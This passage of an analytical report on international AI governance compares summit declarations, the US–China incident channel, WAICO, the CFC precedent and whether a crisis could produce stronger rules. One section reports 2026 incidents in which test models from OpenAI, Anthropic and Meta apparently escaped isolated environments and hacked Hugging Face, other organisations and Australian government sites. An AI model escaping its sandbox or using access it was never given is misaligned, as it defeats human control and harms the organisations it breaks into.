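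American companies made another set of promises on 29 September 2026, five days after Xi's visit to the White House, in an accord that no Chinese company joined. Six firms signed it with Trump, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the audits would be independent and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saw the accord as an invitation for companies to press ahead and police themselves. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

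### Companies that want rules

AI companies have conflicting interests. Anthropic and OpenAI investors have funded opposing sides in American elections. Nvidia loses chip customers under export controls, while American model developers may welcome controls that slow their Chinese rivals. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and safety standards among the subjects on which Anthropic lobbied. A company can favour strict domestic rules while also supporting export controls that make an agreement with China harder.

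Employees may also disagree with their employers. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to help "pace" the industry. The petition came from staff and did not commit the companies to anything, although Hajdari presents it as companies asking for restraint.

A large company might support a global standard to avoid having to follow many different national ones. Suppose separate national rules would cost it 12, a single global standard would cost 8, and no rules would cost nothing. If the company can block the global standard, it will do so unless it sees more than a two-thirds chance that governments will otherwise write separate rules. Its support for an international agreement therefore depends on the threat of national laws. The company may also want the standard because it would put smaller competitors at a disadvantage,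 since Google can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a start-up. The German economy minister Robert Habeck raised this objection about unequal compliance costs to the AI Act in 2023.

### DuPont and the missing substitute

The most hopeful precedent is DuPont, the American chemical company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It opposed regulation for years after scientists identified the threat to the ozone layer in 1974, and it cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely. In 1986, when regulation looked likely again, it supported international limits. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, it said it would stop making CFCs.

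DuPont had commercial reasons to change its mind. Substitutes cost much more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them unless they had to. A rule that applied only in the United States would have left European producers free to sell the cheaper product. An international limit solved both problems and favoured companies that were good at developing new chemicals. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. Profit was probably not the only reason, since DuPont had publicly promised in the 1970s to stop producing CFCs if science showed that they endangered health.

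Whether AI companies could make a similar shift depends on what a rule forbids. If governments banned the release of model weights that could help amateurs make biological weapons, developers could sell supervised access to the same models instead. OpenAI and Anthropic already make most of their money this way, so the ban would cost them little and would hurt competitors that publish their weights. Many of those competitors are Chinese, and their government promotes open models, so the gains from selling supervised access would go mainly to one side of the negotiation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also defends open models, arguing that outsiders can find and fix their faults.

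DuPont could switch to a different refrigerant gas because its customers wanted cold refrigerators and did not care which gas cooled them. AI companies would have no such substitute under a limit on training more capable models, because their customers pay for capability, which the limit would restrict. Frontier models also account for nearly all the business of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft could fall back on other products.

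Chipmakers might gain from an agreement that required secure hardware, because data centres would have to replace or modify their equipment. They would lose sales if the same agreement capped training. A developer would be closer to DuPont's position if it found a way to make models that were demonstrably safer and equally capable, because it would then have good reason to want governments to require that method everywhere, including in China.

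## Which causes go with which outcome

Rivalry, technical difficulty, domestic politics and industry pressure can each explain why AI agreements require so little, but it is harder to explain why one negotiation ends in a declaration that nearly everyone accepts while another ends in a rival organisation or no rules. Comparing eight negotiations gives a rough idea of which causes vary with the outcome.

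### Eight negotiations compared

| Negotiation | Great-power alignment | Ease of verification | Decision rule | Domestic support | Industry stance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Partial | Little to verify | Each state may decline | Good | Favourable | Weak consensus |
| Paris, 2025 | Opposed | Little to verify | Each state may decline | Poor in the US | Little at stake | Weak consensus without the US |
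| New Delhi, 2026 | Opposed | Little to verify | Each state may decline | Poor in the US | Favourable | Weak consensus |
| Council of Europe convention | Not tested | Moderate | Two-thirds vote, but each state may decline | Good in the EU, doubtful in the US | Unclear | Treaty without the critical states |
| Autonomous weapons | US and Russia aligned against a treaty | Hard | Consensus | Unclear | Unclear | Deadlock on binding rules |
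| UN Global Dialogue | Opposed | Nothing to verify | No text to decide on | Poor in the US | Little at stake | No common text |
| US–China incident channel | Partial | Hard | Both must agree | Mixed | Unclear | Weak consensus |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Opposed | Little to verify | Each state may decline | Good in China | Favourable in China | Fragmentation |

Great-power alignment here means that the critical states wanted similar things from a negotiation. Where possible, the entries are based on governments' general positions, because relying on their signatures would make the comparison circular. At Bletchley, the United States and China were both willing to discuss catastrophic risk, although they were already in dispute over chips. By the Paris summit, the United States opposed the multilateral AI governance that China supported, and this was still true in New Delhi,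 at the UN Global Dialogue and when China founded WAICO. On the incident channel, the two countries shared an interest in avoiding false alarms, but *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi was more cautious. China took no part in drafting the Council of Europe convention. On autonomous weapons, ABC News reported that Russia and the United States both want more freedom to develop them.

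The summit declarations and WAICO mostly promise study, training and cooperation, which leaves little to verify. Outsiders can read the laws that parties to the Council of Europe convention pass, but cannot easily tell whether the measures are "appropriate". Limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify because an army can change a drone's software without changing how the drone looks. With the incident channel, neither government can be sure that the other has reported everything.

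The entries for domestic support cover governments and anyone whose consent they need. The Biden administration favoured safety testing at the time of Bletchley, but the Trump administration has rejected global AI governance. The EU could easily ratify the Council of Europe convention because it already had the AI Act, while an American president would probably need the votes of 67 senators to ratify it. The incident channel needed no vote in Congress, though Trump was reluctant to add guardrails. China ratified the WAICO agreement before any other country. Voters and legislators have played little visible part in the weapons talks.

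There is less evidence about industry's role than about the other causes. Executives joined the testing plans at Bletchley and made modest pledges in New Delhi, and Chinese companies have promoted the open-source AI that WAICO supports. Companies were asked to do almost nothing under the Paris statement and the UN Global Dialogue. Drafters of the Council of Europe convention removed its direct coverage of private firms, but nobody has shown that companies were responsible.

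### Which factors change with the outcome

Great-power opposition by itself predicts very little about how a negotiation will end. The four negotiations in which the United States and China were opposed ended in four different ways, from a declaration that both accepted in New Delhi to a Chinese-led organisation that the United States did not join.

The decision rule matches the outcome better, since the only negotiation under the consensus rule is also the only one that deadlocked. But the power to veto doesn't always lead to deadlock, because either government could have refused the incident channel and both agreed to it. The channel is also an exception to the link between easy verification and agreement, since it is hard to verify. A government loses little by agreeing to a channel, even if the other side misuses it.

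Domestic support does not correlate well with the outcome either. The American government was favourable at Bletchley and hostile to global governance in New Delhi, yet it accepted both declarations. The industry's position hardly varies, mainly because none of these texts would seriously restrict what AI companies sell. The clearest cases of industry influence, such as the fight over the EU's AI Act, involve domestic or regional laws.

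The table leaves out what the critical states were expected to do under each text, which may matter more than any of its columns. In early February 2026, both the United States and China declined to endorse the A Coruña text on military AI. Two weeks later, both accepted the New Delhi declaration. Their rivalry, their leaders and their freedom to decline had not changed. But the A Coruña text recommended practical steps to armies, while the New Delhi declaration did not mention risk. The texts also covered different subjects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of those recommendations, but it is one of the better ones available.

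The same American administration rejected the civilian text in Paris and accepted the one in New Delhi, although neither required much on safety. A government may refuse a text that requires little of it because it dislikes what its signature would endorse, which in Paris included the planned UN bodies on AI.

### Three hypotheses

*Opposed critical states and a consensus rule produce deadlock.* The weapons talks seem to support this hypothesis, but it needs rewording because the United States and Russia were not opposed to each other. Both resisted the binding rules that most other governments wanted. A better version is that deadlock follows when a state with a veto prefers no agreement to the text that other states want, and those states will not accept a weaker one. The consensus rule alone does not cause deadlock, since parties to the same convention banned blinding laser weapons under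 that rule in 1995.

Comparing the talks with the General Assembly gives a rough test of the consensus rule's effect. Three weeks after one of the Assembly's committees voted overwhelmingly for negotiations on autonomous weapons, largely the same governments met in Geneva under the consensus rule and could not agree to use the word "negotiate". The Assembly's text was only a recommendation, so governments could vote for it more easily than they could accept a negotiating mandate. Even so, the rule clearly affected what a large majority could adopt. It therefore helps to explain why the talks ended in deadlock rather than a treaty among willing states, but not why they failed to produce strong consensus, since Russia and the United States would probably have stayed out of any treaty adopted by majority vote.

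*Opposed critical states that are free to form clubs produce fragmentation.* WAICO and Pax Silica fit this well, since China and the United States each built a group around its own technology. But governments are almost always free to form clubs, so this freedom cannot explain why they do so at some times and not others. Overlapping groups of friendly governments have also created separate frameworks, including the G7's Hiroshima Process, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention. Great-power opposition may therefore affect how badly the frameworks conflict more than how many there are. It does not prevent common arrangements either, since the United States and China agreed on their incident channel two months after China founded WAICO.

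*Texts that require little of their signatories produce weak consensus.* This is partly true by definition, because agreement on such a text cannot count as strong consensus. The evidence can show whether both critical states accept these texts. They accepted three of the five in the table: Bletchley, New Delhi and the incident channel. The United States refused the Paris statement and stayed out of WAICO. Low requirements look close to necessary for agreement between these two governments at present, but they are not sufficient.

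The Council of Europe convention's exemptions would make it fairly easy for the United States to comply, but getting the convention through the Senate could still be politically difficult. A government considers both difficulties when it decides whether to join.

### Why eight cases cannot settle the question

Five causes with two possible values each can combine in 32 ways, and eight cases can cover at most a quarter of those combinations. The match between the consensus rule and deadlock is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only one of the eight negotiations used that rule and only one deadlocked, so the two would coincide by chance one time in eight.

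The cases are not independent. The three summits were part of one series, and each host reacted to the summits before it. The same two governments appear throughout, so one change of president affects several rows. Between Bletchley and Paris, the American government changed and the host moved the agenda away from safety, so comparing the two summits cannot separate the effects of those changes.

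The causes also influence one another. Companies help shape domestic politics, and rivalry makes governments less willing to admit inspectors. Opposition to a treaty may also partly determine the decision rule. If opponents prefer forums with vetoes, as India does, an analyst could blame the rule for a deadlock that their opposition caused.

Another problem is that none of the eight negotiations ended in strong consensus, so they can help explain why agreements failed in different ways, but not what would have made one succeed. For example, verification looks unimportant in the table because most of these texts contain nothing worth verifying, but governments may have avoided stricter texts because they could not verify compliance. Evidence that verification matters has to come from other fields, such as arms control.

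Classifying the outcomes also takes judgement. Paris counts as a weak consensus here because that category allows one critical state to be missing, but someone who required both critical states to sign would call it a failure. A text that committed its signatories to little led to weak consensus in four of five cases if Paris counts as weak consensus, and in three if it does not. The entries for alignment are even easier to dispute, since one could say that Washington and Beijing were aligned in New Delhi because both wanted a text without obligations.

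### Whether a crisis could break the pattern

These causes change slowly, so some analysts think only a shock could produce strong agreements. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis can make the harm of inaction too obvious to ignore, weaken the groups that normally block change and briefly concentrate authority. They do not think a crisis is desirable or that it guarantees good rules. They advise preparing draft agreements and institutions beforehand, because governments will have little time to design them once a crisis begins.

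They compare three past crises:

| Crisis | Damage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value, with bank failures in many countries at once | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | Stronger cyber response in Britain, but very little new international governance |
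| COVID-19 pandemic | More than 7 million recorded deaths | Mostly separate national responses, and later a pandemic agreement with large gaps |

From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules under four conditions:

- The problem is clear and undeniable.
- The harm falls equally on all the major powers.
- It occurs in a field where people already accept the authority of technical experts.
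- Institutions for coordinating a response already exist.

The financial crisis met all four conditions. Regulators understood how losses spread between banks, every major economy suffered, and central banks and the G20 were ready to act. The resulting Basel rules have no legal force of their own, so national authorities had to put them into law. Under the definitions used for AI, the rules would be a non-binding text that led to large changes. "Weak" consensus can therefore achieve a good deal when governments have a strong reason to follow it. Wilkinson and colleagues add that poorer countries had little influence over rules that affected them.

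WannaCry, malicious software that locked users' files and demanded payment, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack made it clearer that hospitals and other vital services are off limits to state hackers. But they note that UN experts had already developed the relevant norms by 2015, so the attack at most reinforced an existing agreement.

COVID-19 did far more damage but led to little shared governance. Governments disputed where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. The scale of a disaster is therefore a poor guide to what governments will agree on afterwards.

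This argument is circular, because Wilkinson and colleagues derived the conditions from the same cases that seem to support them. Another of their examples does not fit the conditions well. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments adopted a binding convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents in only five months, although the harm fell mainly on the Soviet Union and parts of Europe, and hardly at all on the United States. Equal harm may not be necessary for governments to accept a duty to warn others, which restricts them much less than a limit on nuclear power would.

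Equal harm probably matters more for limits on frontier development. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each government and racing alone is worth 5, unless a catastrophe reduces that to 0. If a government thinks the chance of catastrophe is *q*, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *q*), so restraint is the better response to a restrained rival when *q* exceeds 20 per cent. If a crisis raises China's estimate to 25 per cent but the United States' to only 5 per cent, racing alone is worth 3.75 to China and 4.75 to the United States. The United States would still race, and China would then race too if it expected to get nothing by holding back alone. A crisis therefore helps only if it changes both governments' calculations.

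It could also change them in the wrong direction. If American leaders mistook an accident with a Chinese model for an attack, they might conclude that they needed a larger lead.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

The 2026 incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of the crisis argument. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left an isolated environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and that the models apparently chose Hugging Face because it had information they needed for their task.

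More disclosures followed quickly. Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), and ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) added Meta to the list in August. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) because its models had accessed Australian government websites without permission in June, including a Medicare statistics service. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had told reporters about the breach only days earlier, in late September, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026).

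The strongest responses came from authorities that already had power over the companies. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reported that OpenAI admitted to the inquiry that its initial responses "fell short". In Europe, the EU's AI Office investigated OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it has an exemption for research. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the case as the first real test of the EU's enforcement powers. On 6 December the European Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines.

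The international response was weaker. Apart from the UN scientific panel's analysis, it consisted at most of the dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the agreement followed weeks of growing calls for regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. The incidents may well have helped bring it about, but neither government gave them as the reason, and the two presidents had already discussed new channels in May, before OpenAI's disclosure.

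By early December, governments had not created an international duty to report such incidents, set common limits on how companies test hacking agents, or given any international body the power to investigate. The September channel covers only two countries, so it would not have required anyone to warn Australia.

The incidents met the four conditions only partly:

- **Clarity** was limited. The companies admitted what had happened, but experts disagreed about what it meant. Nate Soares, an author who campaigns against building superhuman AI, called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot. John Thickstun of Cornell University pointed out that OpenAI's stories about dangerous models also tell investors that its models are powerful.
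- **Equal harm** was absent. The companies involved were American, and the known victims included an Australian agency. There was no sign of comparable damage in China.
- **Accepted expertise** was available, since cybersecurity specialists routinely investigate break-ins.
- **Existing institutions** were strong in the EU but weak internationally.

This pattern fits the argument of Wilkinson and colleagues reasonably well, especially their emphasis on institutions. The EU could demand answers within months because it had already passed a law and staffed an office. But the incidents are a weak test of the crisis argument. They caused far less damage than the crises in the comparison, so supporters can reply that a larger shock would have led to agreement. A better test would be an incident that seriously harmed both the United States and China. If the two governments still agreed on nothing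 afterwards, the crisis argument would be much harder to defend.

### How one outcome turns into another

A weak consensus can become stronger when governments make its general promises precise and then binding, as they did on ozone. It helps to have a draft ready in advance. The United States led work on a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol covering another group of refrigerant gases, years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016. Governments have not turned any AI declaration into precise, binding international commitments, and the promises on safety became weaker between the Seoul and New Delhi summits.

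The incident channel may be the easiest agreement to strengthen. The United States and China could define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting it and later make reporting mandatory, as governments did for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl. But the nuclear convention does not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could similarly exclude military systems or models that companies keep for internal use, which are among the cases the other side would most want to know about.

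Rival frameworks could converge on similar tasks without merging. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. They found near-term cooperation most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and shared risk categories. The experts ranked military use as the most severe danger. Their answers fit the negotiating record, in which governments have agreed most easily on tasks that reveal few secrets and have made the least progress on weapons. If WAICO and the Western frameworks adopted the same incident categories, governance would still be fragmented, but companies and governments could compare reports across frameworks.

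Deadlock can turn into fragmentation if supporters of a weapons treaty give up on the Geneva talks and write one elsewhere. The treaty's members would have binding limits for the first time, so fragmentation might be better than deadlock in this case. But a separate treaty could also give Russia and the United States a reason to promote a looser text of their own. Governments that wanted to avoid a ban could then point to that text as the alternative.
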